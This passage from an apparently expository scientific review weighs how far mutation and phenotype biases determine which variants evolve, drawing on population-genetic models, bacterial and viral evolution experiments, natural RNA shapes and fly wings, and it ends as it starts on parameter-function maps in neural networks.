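The equilibrium account applies only to populations that have had time to reach equilibrium. For a single site with two codons, *Synonymous codon usage and selection on proteins* estimates that this takes around 1/μ generations in both small and large populations. In simulations by Haldane and colleagues, ten-letter sequences took a similar time, about four million generations at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁶.

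The researchers then asked whether transcription factor binding sites in baker's yeast could be at equilibrium. These sites are short stretches of DNA where proteins that switch genes on and off attach. At the yeast's mutation rate, reaching equilibrium would take about five billion generations, or roughly two million years, which is less than the five to ten million years since the species split from its closest relative. The yeast's estimated effective population size is ten million, below the 27 million at which the assumption of rare mutants would fail. Both conditions are plausibly met, but not by a wide margin.

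Haldane and colleagues assumed equilibrium and inferred the fitness of binding sites by comparing how often sites of each binding strength occur in the genome with how often they would occur without selection. For all twelve transcription factors they analysed, stronger binding meant higher fitness. For the factor RPN4, the analysis strongly supported a near-lethal effect of losing a binding site, which fits poorly with a database of yeast genes that lists RPN4 itself as nonessential. Haldane and colleagues could not rule out that the variation among sites reflects changing selection instead of drift.

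Schaper and Louis object that a population evolving on a large genotype-phenotype map may never come close to equilibrium. They call evolutionary search "deeply non-ergodic", meaning that a population does not visit all the available phenotypes in any realistic time. In their simulation of 20-letter RNA, 1/μ was only 100,000 generations, yet thousands of accessible structures had still not appeared after two billion. The estimate of 1/μ holds for codons and binding sites because a few mutations lead from almost any state to any other, but it does not hold for a map in which some phenotypes are many orders of magnitude rarer than others.

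Fitness valleys cause a similar delay, as in the earlier two-peak example. Such a population will eventually spend nearly all its time on the fitter peak, as the equilibrium formula implies, but the formula does not help predict what the population will look like after a million generations.

Despite this objection, the equilibrium account is still useful for large maps. Detailed balance holds separately for each pair of genotypes, so the same formula applies to any group of phenotypes that the population moves back and forth between many times, even if it has never found the others. If a population moves repeatedly among a dozen frequent RNA structures while selection stays constant, G × w^(2(N−1)) gives their relative shares. Whether a fitter structure outside this group ever joins it depends on that structure's discovery time.

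## Does the effect survive when mutations are plentiful?

A larger supply of mutants shortens every discovery time. Once the supply is large enough, the fitter phenotype is present before the more frequent one has taken over, and the head start from mutation matters little. Both sides of the dispute accept this but disagree about how many mutations it takes. Stoltzfus points out that the two-variant model has simple solutions only at its extremes. When mutants are very rare, the odds are B/K, and when the population is so large that every variant is present immediately, the fittest variant wins. He knew of no solution for the range in between in 2018, so the evidence there comes from simulations, models of special cases and rough estimates.

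### Clonal interference

Clonal interference occurs when the wait for the next successful beneficial mutant is shorter than the time such a mutant takes to spread. According to *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, this happens in many microbial evolution experiments. In an asexual population, each mutation stays in the lineage where it arose, so the lineages compete until one displaces the others.

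Clonal interference favours the fitter variant because a fitter mutant can win even if it arises later. According to *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection*, a mutation takes about ln(Ns)/s generations to spread. In a population of one million, that is about 920 generations for phenotype A, which has a 1% advantage, and 115 for phenotype B, which has a 10% advantage. A mutant with phenotype B can therefore arise 700 generations after the successful A mutant and still overtake it. While they compete directly, B's larger advantage matters in every generation, not only in the first few.

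*Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) shows that this begins while beneficial mutations are still rare. In its simulations, they arise at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per individual, so a population of 100,000 produces one only every ten generations. At about that size, the mutations that become fixed already tend to have larger effects than those fixed in smaller populations. *Evolution of Ivermectin Resistance in the Nematode Model Caenorhabditis elegans* reports a similar shift in a model of drug resistance with six resistance genes. In populations of 200 worms, every resistance mutation had a similar chance of fixing, but in populations of 1,000 or 2,000, those with larger effects were more likely to dominate.

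Common mutations of small effect may still spread if a lineage carrying one acquires a second before a fitter competitor displaces it. Fogle, Nagle and Desai (2008) simulated this in *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, using mutations whose benefits combine without epistasis. Competition strongly suppressed small-effect mutations, but less than predicted by a theory that ignores double mutants. When large-effect mutations were rare enough, combinations of smaller ones suppressed them too. Acquiring a second mutation helps a frequent phenotype only if the benefits can combine. Two alternative folds of the same RNA strand cannot combine, although either could gain from mutations elsewhere in the genome.

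### How closely adaptation follows mutation rates

Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, measured how the effect fades as mutations become more plentiful. They sorted adaptive changes in proteins into 354 types, each leading from one codon to one new amino acid. If f is the frequency of the codon in the genome and μ the rate of the mutation, their model expects the number of adaptive changes of that type to be proportional to

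f × μ^β.

With β = 1, a change that mutation produces four times as often is also four times as common among adaptive changes. With β = 0.5 it is twice as common, and with β = 0 its mutation rate makes no difference.

They then simulated haploid populations with a genome of 500 codons. A set fraction of protein-altering mutations was beneficial, with advantages drawn from an exponential distribution, and the rest were harmful. In each run they recorded the beneficial mutations on the first sequence to reach fixation. They made 50 estimates of β for every combination of population size, mutation rate and beneficial fraction, using 1,000 runs for each estimate.

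At the lowest supply, an Nμ of about 0.0001, β was close to 1. It approached 0 at high supply, with most of the fall between Nμ values of 0.01 and 1, as Cano and colleagues note in their 2023 review. If μ is the rate per DNA letter, a gene of 1,500 letters receives about 15 new mutants per generation at an Nμ of 0.01 and 1,500 at an Nμ of 1. Mutation rates therefore keep nearly their full influence well beyond the strict origin-fixation regime, but eventually lose it.

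At low and intermediate mutation supply, Cano and colleagues found that their predictions were more accurate when a larger fraction of mutations was beneficial. More kinds of beneficial mutation might have been expected to increase competition and so weaken the link with mutation rates. Their explanation is that the rate of one kind of DNA change affects about 60 of the 354 types at once. If only a few specific mutations are beneficial, the outcome depends on which ones these happen to be, and broad differences in mutation rate predict it poorly. With many diverse beneficial mutations, these chance effects average out. A high supply makes the predictions less accurate, because the same few mutations succeed in run after run. At the highest supply, the predictions were poor whatever the beneficial fraction.

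The 2023 review adds that mutation bias remains influential at any mutation supply in an infinite-sites model, where no mutation occurs twice. If two classes of mutation have the same range of fitness effects but one arises four times as often, the fittest mutant out of thousands is still four times as likely to come from the more common class. But a real gene has a finite number of possible mutations. Once the supply is large enough to produce all of them, the fittest one wins every time, however rarely it arises.

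*Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution* found the same limit in simulations on the fitness landscapes of binding sites. With many mutants and strong selection, mutation bias had no effect on whether a population reached the highest peak.

More mutation does not always weaken the effect, however. *Mutation-biased adaptation is consequential even in large bacterial populations* combines simulations with experiments on two strains of *Escherichia coli* that have raised mutation rates and different mutation biases. It concludes that the effect of mutation bias can even intensify in large populations, depending on how closely the bias aligns with selection. This makes sense if mutation happens to favour the fittest variants, because bias and selection then push towards the same result, whereas in the contest between A and B they push towards different ones.

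These simulations used the kind of bias found in DNA mutation. In the three species that Cano and colleagues studied, the rates of the six types of DNA change differ by a factor of about 5 to 15. A β near zero means that differences of this size no longer matter, but we can't infer from it what happens when one phenotype arises a million times as often as another.

### Two traits adapting at once

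A large asexual population that keeps adapting contains individuals with different numbers of beneficial mutations. Their fitness distribution is a hump that moves steadily towards higher values, which theorists model as a travelling wave. New mutations matter mostly at the front of the wave, because fitter lineages soon outcompete those that start further back.

Travelling-wave models with two traits can test the effect of mutation bias under heavy clonal interference. Mutations that improve the first trait are more frequent, while those that improve the second have larger effects. Let U be the rate of beneficial mutations for a trait, s their advantage, and v the speed at which the trait would raise fitness if it were the only one adapting. The trait with the higher v dominates and the other stalls. The first trait therefore dominates only if its mutations are frequent enough to make up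 for their smaller effects. How frequent they must be depends on how v varies with U and s.

If mutants are rare, successful ones arise at a rate of NU × 2s and each adds s to fitness, so

v = 2NUs².

The advantage counts twice, once for survival and once for the gain itself, which makes v twice as sensitive to s as to U. A trait whose mutations have a 1% larger effect can therefore be matched by one with 2% more mutations. (The odds B/K contain s only once because they ask which variant fixes, and not how much fitness it adds.)

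In larger populations, further mutants arise at the front before earlier ones have fixed. More mutations then speed up adaptation only slightly, because the main constraint is how fast selection can spread them. Offsetting a small proportional difference in s takes a proportional difference in U ten to twelve times as large. If this ratio also held for large differences, offsetting a doubling of s would take roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times as many mutations (2¹⁰ to 2¹²). Ordinary biases in DNA mutation are far smaller than that, but differences in phenotype frequency can exceed it.

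The requirement falls back to two when U is larger than s, even though clonal interference is then pervasive. Lineages acquire many small mutations before selection can sort them. Adaptation then depends on the variation in fitness that mutation adds each generation, which is proportional to Us², so s is again squared. The influence of mutation bias therefore doesn't simply decline as interference intensifies.

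These models assume that beneficial mutations never run out. *The traveling wave approach to asexual evolution* (2007) notes that its version of the theory stops applying once the front of the wave reaches the best possible genome. The results therefore apply better to traits that many small mutations can improve than to a single choice between phenotypes A and B.

### When the fitter variant stays scarce

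For such a choice, the length of a sweep gives a rough condition. Let the common variant have mutation rate μ₁ and advantage s₁, and the fitter variant μ₂ and s₂. A successful mutant of the common variant takes about ln(Ns₁)/s₁ generations to spread. During this time the population produces Nμ₂ fitter mutants per generation, and a share of about 2s₂ of them would succeed. Multiplying the three gives 2Nμ₂(s₂/s₁)ln(Ns₁). For typical values, 2 ln(Ns₁) is about as large as ln N, so the expected number of successful fitter mutants during the sweep is roughly

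X = Nμ₂(s₂/s₁) ln N.

The chance that there are none is about e^(−X). If X is well below 1, the common variant usually completes its sweep without interference. The only mutation rate in X is that of the fitter variant, so the common variant can still sweep when the total supply of mutations is very large.

In *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations*, Schenk, Zwart and colleagues compare a common mutation, with a rate of 10⁻⁸ and an advantage of 0.1%, to one that arises a hundred times less often. If mutants are rare, the less frequent mutation needs a hundred times the benefit to have an equal chance. In a population of 200 million, it needs only twice the benefit. X is then 0.76, which gives the common mutation a 47% chance of an undisturbed sweep, so the rough condition puts the point of equal chances close to where their calculation does.

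The condition also explains why the odds in the earlier simulations fell below B/K long before the common variant stopped winning. The fitter variant can win by arising first, with a probability of about K/B if that is small, or by arising during its rival's sweep, with a probability of about X. The second route becomes more likely than the first when Nμ₁ ln N exceeds 1. The simulations of the two-variant model used a μ₁ of 10⁻⁵, so Nμ₁ ln N was 0.07 for 1,000 individuals, where the odds matched B/K, and 0.9 for 10,000, where the odds had fallen below B/K.

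The odds stop following B/K once the common variant is plentiful, but the common variant still wins most of the time until the fitter one is plentiful too. Between these two thresholds, the odds are about 1/X, so they still rise in proportion to the bias. The population sizes at the two thresholds differ by a factor of about B/K. This factor is only 2 when B is 4 and K is 2, which is why modest DNA biases soon lose their effect, but it is 100,000 with a millionfold bias and K = 10.

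The opening example at the higher mutation rate lies between the two thresholds. With 100 new mutants per generation in a population of 1,000, phenotype A is plentiful, but X is only 0.07, so A takes over first in more than nine out of ten populations. With 10,000 individuals, X is about 0.9, and A and B are about equally likely to take over first. With 100,000, X is 11.5, and B nearly always takes over first.

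The next table shows how far this threshold moves if the fitter phenotype is rarer, where φ is the share of mutations that produce it. The table assumes a population of one million, sequences of 100 letters and a tenfold larger advantage for the fitter phenotype.

| φ of the fitter phenotype | Total new mutations per generation at which X = 1 | Mutation rate per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 7 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
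| 10⁻⁵ | 700 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 70,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 70 million | 0.7 |

In the last row, seven out of ten letters would have to change in every generation, which no lineage could survive. A population of this size therefore cannot make such a phenotype plentiful at any survivable mutation rate. Svensson states that when many mutations arise in every generation, the one with the highest selection coefficient will fix. This is true only if the fittest mutation is among those that arise.

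X has two weaknesses. First, it accounts only for direct competition between A and B. In an asexual population, a beneficial mutation in another gene can also displace A's lineage before A fixes. Because A spreads more slowly than B, it is exposed to this risk for longer, which shifts the odds towards B even if B is scarce. Second, X covers only the first takeover. If a single mutation can turn A into B, a larger Nμ₂ also shortens the time A stays dominant.

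### Standing variation and recombination

The calculation so far assumes that the fitter variant is absent at the start. A variant that rarely arises is usually absent from the standing variation if it was harmful before the environment changed. In the opening example at the higher mutation rate, an earlier disadvantage of 1% would leave 0.1 copies of B in the population on average. Each copy has an 18% chance of success once selection favours it, so at most about 2% of populations already contain a copy that will succeed.

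A variant that mutation almost never produces can still win. If it made no difference to fitness before the change, drift may already have made it common, or migrants may bring it from a population where selection favoured it earlier.

Population bottlenecks, by contrast, remove variants. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* describes how bacteria lose diversity as they pass through an infected host's defences. According to the paper, this loss alone does not guarantee that mutation bias will be decisive, because repeated bottlenecks also add drift and some strains evolve higher mutation rates during infection. At normal mutation rates, though, an adaptive mutation that arises early can dominate.

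Fogle and colleagues note that in sexual populations, recombination can bring competing mutations in different genes together in one genome, so that both fix. If their benefits add up, mutation bias affects only which one fixes first. Recombination also lets each mutation spread independently of the genome in which it arose, which removes much of the interference from other genes.

Recombination cannot combine two states of the same site, or two folds of one RNA molecule. These exclude each other even in sexual populations, and X still describes their competition. Recombination therefore does most to remove competition between variants in traits that depend on many genes with abundant variation, which are also the traits for which Svensson's side has the strongest case.

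### Svensson's conditions one by one

The next table applies these results to the six conditions. "Arrival bias" here means that a variant fixes before a fitter one because it arises more often. The last column refers to the equilibrium account for rare mutants.

| Condition | For arrival bias | For the equilibrium account |
|---|---|---|
| Small population | Strengthens it by keeping the fitter variant scarce | Necessary, unless fitness differences are tiny |
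| Weak selection | Not necessary | Necessary |
| High mutation rate | Not necessary, and harmful once the fitter variant is plentiful | Not necessary, since the formula assumes rare mutants |
| Little standing variation | Necessary, but only for the fitter variant | Not necessary in the long run |
| Limited clonal interference | Necessary only where it lets the fitter variant win | Assumed by the formula |
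| Reciprocal sign epistasis | Not necessary for the first win, but can make it last | Not necessary, though it slows the approach to equilibrium |

The fitter variant is always plentiful in a large enough population, but the size required depends on μ₂ and can range from thousands of individuals to far more than any real population contains. Population structure also matters. In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, large well-mixed populations of this bacterium fixed more large-effect mutants than equally large populations divided into a central patch with satellites, which is consistent with weaker clonal interference in the divided populations.

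The overall strength of selection largely cancels out. If both variants' advantages double, twice as many of the fitter mutants would succeed, but the common variant also sweeps twice as fast. X depends only on the ratio of the two advantages, so a large relative difference between them hinders the effect, rather than strong selection in general.

High mutation rates matter for mutation pressure and for survival of the flattest, neither of which depends on which variant arises first.

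In their reply, Cano and colleagues say that Svensson also restricts the effect to strict origin-fixation conditions and to drift. Strict origin-fixation conditions are necessary only to prove that the odds are exactly B/K, and drift is necessary only for the equilibrium account. Standing variation and clonal interference can abolish the effect, but Svensson states these two conditions too broadly, because abundant variation and intense competition don't harm the common variant as long as the fitter one is absent.

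Researchers still dispute how often fitter variants are missing in nature. Data on the adaptive changes that did occur cannot fully settle this. Estimates of β from such data, like the 0.71 that Gitschlag and colleagues obtained across 14 species, show that mutation rates matter, but not which better variants never arose.

An experiment could come closer by making every single-mutation variant of a gene, measuring the fitness of each and the rate at which it arises, and then letting many replicate populations of different sizes adapt to the same conditions. If scarcity is the deciding factor, the outcome should switch to the fitter variant where Nμ₂(s₂/s₁)ln N is around 1. The population size at which this happens would differ greatly between pairs of variants, even though the total mutation rate is the same for all of them. For natural populations, the corresponding evidence would be whether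 the variant that spread was new or old when selection began to favour it, and whether a fitter alternative was already present.

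## What experiments and natural populations show

The most direct way to test whether mutation bias affects adaptation is to change the bias and let the same organism adapt again. Biologists have done this in bacteria by disabling DNA repair, which changes the rates of whole classes of mutations, and by editing the DNA around a single site, which changes the rate of one mutation.

### Changing the bias

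In 2015, Alejandro Couce and colleagues exposed 192 lines of *E. coli* to increasing concentrations of the antibiotic cefotaxime. The lines descended from a normal strain and two mutators, whose faulty DNA repair raises their mutation rate. One mutator, *mutH*, mainly produces transitions, which swap A with G or C with T. The other, *mutT*, mainly produces transversions (all other single-letter changes), in particular A–T to C–G changes. According to the 2023 review by Cano and colleagues, most resistance mutations were in the gene *ftsI*, where the *mutH* lines tended to have transitions and the *mutT* lines A–T to C–G changes. Both mutators had raised mutation rates and faced the same antibiotic, so the difference in their resistance mutations most likely came from the kinds of mutation they produced.

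In *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built*, Horton, Flanagan and colleagues (2021) changed the rate of a single mutation. They worked with two strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that could no longer swim because they lacked a working copy of a regulatory gene. On soft agar, such cells use up the nutrients around them, and any mutant that regains the ability to swim spreads outwards. In AR2, 23 of 24 populations regained swimming through the same mutation, from A to C at position 289 of the gene *ntrB*. Populations of Pf0-2x regained it through many different mutations, but never this one.

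Near position 289, the two strains differ at six letters that have no effect on the protein. Horton and colleagues gave each strain the other's six letters and repeated the experiment. These are the results on a medium with few nutrients:

| Strain | Six silent letters | Populations with the position 289 mutation |
|---|---|---|
| AR2 | Its own | 23 of 24 |
| AR2 | From Pf0-2x | 0 of 8 |
| Pf0-2x | Its own | 0 of 22 |
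| Pf0-2x | From AR2 | 8 of 10 |

Selection does not explain this pattern. When the researchers started the position 289 mutant and two other *ntrB* mutants together, the position 289 mutant led the spread in only 4 of 15 trials, and the three did not differ significantly. When it started three or six hours after the others, it led in none of 16 trials. The mutant also swam normally in AR2 cells with the six letters from Pf0-2x, so the swap had made the mutation rarer without making it less useful.

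Horton, Cherry and colleagues (2025), in *GnT Motifs Can Increase T:A→G:C Mutation Rates Over 1000-fold in Bacteria*, traced the hotspot to a short pattern, a run of Gs followed by a T that often mutates to G. They estimated its effect from nearly 1.5 million mutations in natural *Salmonella*. A T with four Gs before it mutates to G about 6 to 1,100 times as often as a T with none, depending on the neighbouring letters. The same pattern probably explains an earlier result for another *P. fluorescens* gene, *fuzY*. At least 59 different mutations in this gene can produce the same new type of colony, but one of them accounted for 28 of 112 cases.

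### A hotspot that leads to slower swimmers

In these experiments, the frequent mutation was about as good as its main competitors. In *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, Flanagan, Horton and Taylor (2023) looked for conditions in which the frequent mutation was worse. They compared Pf0-2x with its hotspot version in nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor media.

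The hotspot strain regained swimming in 2 to 6 days, while the strain without the hotspot took 3 to 13. Nutrients strongly affected which genes mutated in the strain without the hotspot, but the hotspot strain nearly always evolved the same mutation in both media. In the rich medium this was only a small disadvantage, because most alternatives were no better. But in the poor medium, 13 of the 16 mutants that had evolved there without the hotspot swam faster than the hotspot mutant. The fastest of them also outcompeted it when the two started in equal numbers.

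Flanagan and colleagues then put non-swimming cells with and without the hotspot on the same plates. The hotspot cells regained swimming first and took over the leading edge on all six plates with the rich medium and five of the six with the poor one. On the remaining plate, both types began to swim at the same time.

This is the closest experimental match to phenotypes A and B. In the poor medium, a frequent mutation usually won even though better ones were available, because it arose sooner. The comparison is limited because the first swimmers spread into unoccupied agar, which probably gave them a larger head start than they would have had in a well-mixed population. The researchers also sampled the winners soon after they appeared, so we don't know how long a slower swimmer would have kept its lead.

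### Ordinary differences in mutation rate

Mutators and strong hotspots are unusual. MacLean and colleagues (2010) measured the differences among ordinary mutations in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They let 284 cultures evolve resistance to rifampicin and found 35 different mutations in the gene *rpoB*, many of them more than once. Mutation rates varied 30-fold and expected fixation probabilities only about twofold, so mutation rates should have influenced the outcome more.

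Cano and colleagues show that how often a mutation evolved was roughly proportional to how often it arose. The two mutations that evolved most often were only in the middle of the fitness range. Mutation rates and selection coefficients were uncorrelated, so differences in fitness cannot explain the result. The main weakness is that MacLean and colleagues measured mutation rates for only 11 of the 35 mutations.

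Viruses that infect bacteria give similar results. In 20 populations of the virus ϕX174, the most common adaptive mutation arose six times but ranked only fourth in fitness. A later study repeated the experiment with three more viruses, and the most common mutation was not the most beneficial one in any of the four. Of the 80 adaptive changes, 74 were transitions.

The review also describes a human case, in which some mutations make blood-forming cells multiply faster than their neighbours. The gene most often involved is *DNMT3A*, where the most common of these mutations replaces the amino acid arginine at position 882 with histidine. Replacing the arginine with cysteine gives the cells a larger growth advantage but happens less often.

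### Adaptation outside the laboratory

Researchers usually don't know the mutation rate or selection coefficient of each variant in a natural population, so Stoltzfus and McCandlish used a simpler test. Every DNA letter can change by one transition or two transversions. If mutation is unbiased and the two kinds of change are equally beneficial, adaptive changes should include one transition for every two transversions. In most species, transitions arise two to four times as often as this ratio implies.

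One survey covered adaptive changes that had evolved more than once in ten natural systems, including resistance to insecticides and adaptation to high altitude. There were 132 transitions and 99 transversions, 2.7 times the expected ratio of 1 to 2. HIV's adaptation to a single drug contributed 41 of the transitions and 4 of the transversions. Without those HIV changes, the counts are 91 and 95, almost twice the expected ratio.

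In *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, researchers can compare transitions and transversions that produce the same protein, which avoids the objection that transitions might tend to produce better proteins. Three single-letter mutations, one transition and two transversions, replace the amino acid methionine with isoleucine. If all three were equally likely, there would be one transition for every two transversions. Instead, two partly overlapping datasets of antibiotic-resistant strains contain 88 transitions to 49 transversions and 96 to 39. Selection on the protein cannot explain this surplus, and effects of the DNA letters themselves would have to be surprisingly large to do so.

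Birds that live at high altitude show a different bias. In birds and mammals, mutations are unusually frequent where a C is followed by a G. Of ten amino acid changes that plausibly helped haemoglobin bind oxygen at altitude, six came from mutations at such sites, while one would be expected by chance.

Cano and colleagues caution that such cases are a small and uneven sample. Most studies of adaptation never identify the mutations responsible, and some identify the wrong ones. Neutral mutations also follow mutation rates, so mistaking them for adaptive ones makes mutation bias seem more important than it is.

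### Estimates of β from real adaptation

Transitions and transversions are broad classes that together contain six types of single-base change. In 2022, Cano and colleagues compared adaptive changes with the mutation rates of all six types, which they took from separate studies. They estimated β, an exponent that is 1 if adaptation is proportional to mutation rates and 0 if it does not depend on them.

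| Species | Adaptive changes | Range of mutation rates | β ± standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 713, from laboratory evolution | 5.6-fold | 1.05 ± 0.08 | 0.89 to 1.21 |
| *E. coli* | 602, from laboratory evolution | 4.7-fold | 0.98 ± 0.14 | 0.71 to 1.25 |
| *M. tuberculosis* | 4,413, from antibiotic-resistant clinical samples | 14.7-fold | 0.85 ± 0.23 | 0.31 to 1.37 |

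All three estimates are compatible with a proportional effect but not with zero effect. The tuberculosis estimate is much less certain than the other two and would also fit a fairly weak effect.

The main problem with the yeast and *E. coli* data is hitchhiking, in which a neutral mutation spreads because it is in the same genome as a beneficial one. Selection does not favour hitchhikers for their own effects, so they follow mutation rates and push β towards 1. Cano and colleagues estimate that hitchhikers make up about 24% of the yeast changes and 13% of those in *E. coli*. The effect remained strong when they removed up to 40% of the changes, assuming the worst case, in which hitchhikers follow mutation rates exactly. It would lose statistical significance only if about 65% of the yeast changes or 44% of the *E. coli* changes were hitchhikers. The tuberculosis data avoid the problem because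 experiments have confirmed that the mutations cause resistance.

Mutation rates may explain only a small part of what evolved even when β is near 1. The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of each kind of change was 0.68 in yeast, 0.41 in *E. coli* and only 0.16 in tuberculosis. One mutation in the tuberculosis gene *katG* accounts for 445 of the 4,413 changes, because it protects the bacterium against the drug isoniazid. Only a few mutations protect against any given drug, so selection largely determines which sites change. Mutation rates then make some of the useful changes more common than others.

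β is close to 1 in yeast and *E. coli*, even though clonal interference is common in laboratory evolution and lowers β in simulations. This may be partly because many different mutations are useful. The *E. coli* dataset alone contains 492 different mutations. When so many can help, the mutations that win, even under intense competition, come more often from the classes that arise more often.

### Beneficial mutations that past evolution left unused

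If mutation bias limits which variants arise in a population, long evolution under one bias should use up the common types of beneficial mutation and leave more of the rare types. A population whose bias reversed would then produce more beneficial mutations. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, tested this with *E. coli*, in which 54% of single-letter mutations are transitions, compared with the 33% expected without bias.

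Researchers deleted repair genes to make six strains, whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. They let mutations accumulate with as little selection as possible, picked about 100 descendants of each strain that each carried a single new mutation, and measured how fast these grew in two media. Strains that mostly produced transversions had the highest share of beneficial mutations, and strains with a stronger bias towards transitions had a share up to ten times smaller. The *mutT* strain's higher mutation rate alone would have given it about 250 times the normal supply of beneficial mutations. Because a larger share of its mutations were also beneficial, the supply was about 650 times normal in one medium and 400 times in the other.

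The explanation that past evolution used up the beneficial transitions is less certain than the measurements. *E. coli* also has a slight bias towards mutations that replace G–C pairs with A–T pairs (64%, compared with 50% without bias). The theory predicts that reversing this bias should also be beneficial, but Sane and colleagues found no benefit. The bias may be too slight for the benefit to be measurable, or transversions may be more beneficial in *E. coli* for some other reason. If transversions are also more beneficial in other species, selection is an even less likely explanation for the surplus of transitions among adaptive changes.

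*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) cites the experiment by Sane and colleagues as direct support for the prediction that changing the bias can redirect adaptation. This slightly overstates the result, because Sane and colleagues measured which mutations were available but did not let the strains adapt.

### The gap between tested and theoretical biases

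Together, these experiments make a strong case that differences in mutation rate influence which adaptations evolve. They don't directly test the larger claim about phenotype bias, because the differences they cover are much smaller:

| What differs in frequency | Size of the difference | Compared with real adaptation? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions and transversions, relative to no bias | 2- to 4-fold | Yes, in many species |
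| The six types of DNA change within a species | 5- to 15-fold | Yes, in the β estimates |
| Rifampicin resistance mutations | 30-fold | Yes, in 284 cultures |
| Hotspot mutations, relative to the same change elsewhere | Up to about 1,100-fold | Yes, at a few sites |
| Mutations that create a promoter, by starting sequence | About 200-fold | No |
| RNA structures of 20 letters | About ten orders of magnitude | No |

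Most of the entries also concern the chemistry of mutation rather than the map from genotype to phenotype. The promoter measurements are more relevant to that map. A promoter is a stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA. *Emergence Biases in Molecular Evolution* (Fuqua and Vakirlis, 2026) compiles experiments in which researchers randomly mutated *E. coli* sequences with no promoter activity and counted how many mutants gained it. Even within one category of similar sequences, the share ranged from 0.2% to 41%. φ for one function therefore depends heavily on the starting sequence. A contest like the one between A and B would require two functions that the same sequence can gain at very different rates.

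In theory, the odds B/K apply to biases of any size or source, as long as mutants are rare. The roughly proportional effects in the rifampicin experiment and the β estimates support this.

The evidence lacks an example of a phenotype that is fitter than the one that evolves but that mutation produces so rarely that populations miss it. Such a phenotype would not appear in any replicate of an ordinary evolution experiment, so researchers would have to construct it, confirm that it is fitter, and measure how rarely mutation produces it. The fast swimmer that Flanagan and colleagues tested did outcompete the phenotype that usually evolves, but mutation produced it readily enough for it to evolve within days in a strain without the hotspot.

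### Natural RNA structures

Natural RNA molecules provide indirect evidence about much larger biases. Dingle and colleagues used the same program to fold random sequences of 40 to 126 letters and natural non-coding RNAs, which function without being translated into protein. They grouped similar structures into broader shapes so that each occurred often enough to be counted.

Natural RNAs 126 letters long had only 68 of an estimated 10¹² possible shapes. Sampling about 1,000 to 1,000,000 random sequences, depending on length, was enough to find essentially all the natural shapes. Shapes common among random sequences were also common in nature. The correlation between the logarithms of the two frequencies was 0.86 to 0.95, depending on length, across several orders of magnitude. Transfer RNA was more common in the database than expected, probably because researchers have studied it heavily.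 Results were similar in a second database, where structures are determined by comparing related sequences instead of folding them.

Dingle and colleagues conclude that phenotype bias, rather than selection, is the ultimate cause. They make a good case that bias limits which shapes evolve, since selection alone would reproduce the frequencies found by random sampling only if fitness happened to rise with frequency in just the right way. This is possible, since frequent shapes tend to be more robust to mutation, which selection can favour, and many rare shapes may be useless.

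The match also does not show that frequent shapes prevail over fitter ones. Selection may act mainly on details that the broad shapes leave out, such as the exact sequence at a binding site. If the shapes are about equally fit, their frequencies should follow the number of sequences that produce them, as the equilibrium account also predicts. Biologists already agree that bias affects neutral changes of this kind.

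Researchers could separate these explanations by making common and rare shapes in equal numbers and testing how well each performs the same task, such as binding a particular molecule. If the rare shapes did worse, selection would be enough to explain their absence. If some did better, researchers could start populations from common shapes, select for performance on the task, and see whether the populations settled on an inferior common shape.

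### Fly wings

Fly wings vary more easily in some directions than in others. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, measured this in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* using earlier data on how new mutations change the wing, and in a distantly related fly, *Sepsis punctum*, using differences between the left and right wings of the same individual. An individual's two wings share the same genes and environment, so they differ only through accidents of development. Rohner and Berger compared both patterns with the wings of 933 species whose lineages began to diverge about 185 million years ago. The species differed most in the directions in which mutation and development produce more variation, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.87.

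A shortage of suitable mutations is an unlikely cause of this pattern, although it looks like bias directing evolution. In every direction Rohner and Berger examined, the species had diverged about 10,000 times less than drift alone would predict from the rate of new mutations. Mutation therefore supplied far more variation than this divergence required, even in the directions where it supplied less. Much of that variation might be unusable if the mutations responsible also did harm elsewhere in the body. Rohner and Berger looked for such side effects in 71 genetic lines of *S. punctum* and found none, although their test could have missed small ones.

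Some researchers consider it plausible that selection shaped both the bias in how mutations affect wing traits and the differences between species, though this is disputed. If selection favoured certain combinations of wing traits for millions of years, it could have changed development so that mutations now tend to produce those combinations. The bias would then be a result of past selection, and its match with the differences between species would not show that it had caused them.

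To test whether selection can change the mutational bias, researchers could select flies for many generations for a wing shape that mutation rarely produces, then let new mutations accumulate with as little selection as possible. If these mutations produced more variation in the selected direction than new mutations in unselected control flies, selection would have changed the bias. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because even a long experiment is very short compared with 185 million years.

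## Do neural networks find functions in proportion to their frequency?

No evolution experiment has measured how rarely mutation produces a phenotype that populations fail to find. This kind of measurement is easier in neural networks, because researchers can draw random parameters millions of times, train the same network millions of times, and count which functions each process produces. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo, Ard Louis and Chris Mingard argue that the two counts largely agree. Many functions fit a given training set, and they think training mostly finds the ones that the most parameter settings produce. Their argument has the same form as the one based on the evolutionary simulations described earlier, which Louis and Camargo also worked on.

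### How often random parameters produce a function

The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. Parameters vary continuously, so researchers cannot count settings as they count RNA sequences. Instead, they choose a probability distribution over the parameters, usually similar to the one used to initialize training, and estimate P(f), the probability that parameters drawn from it produce the function f.

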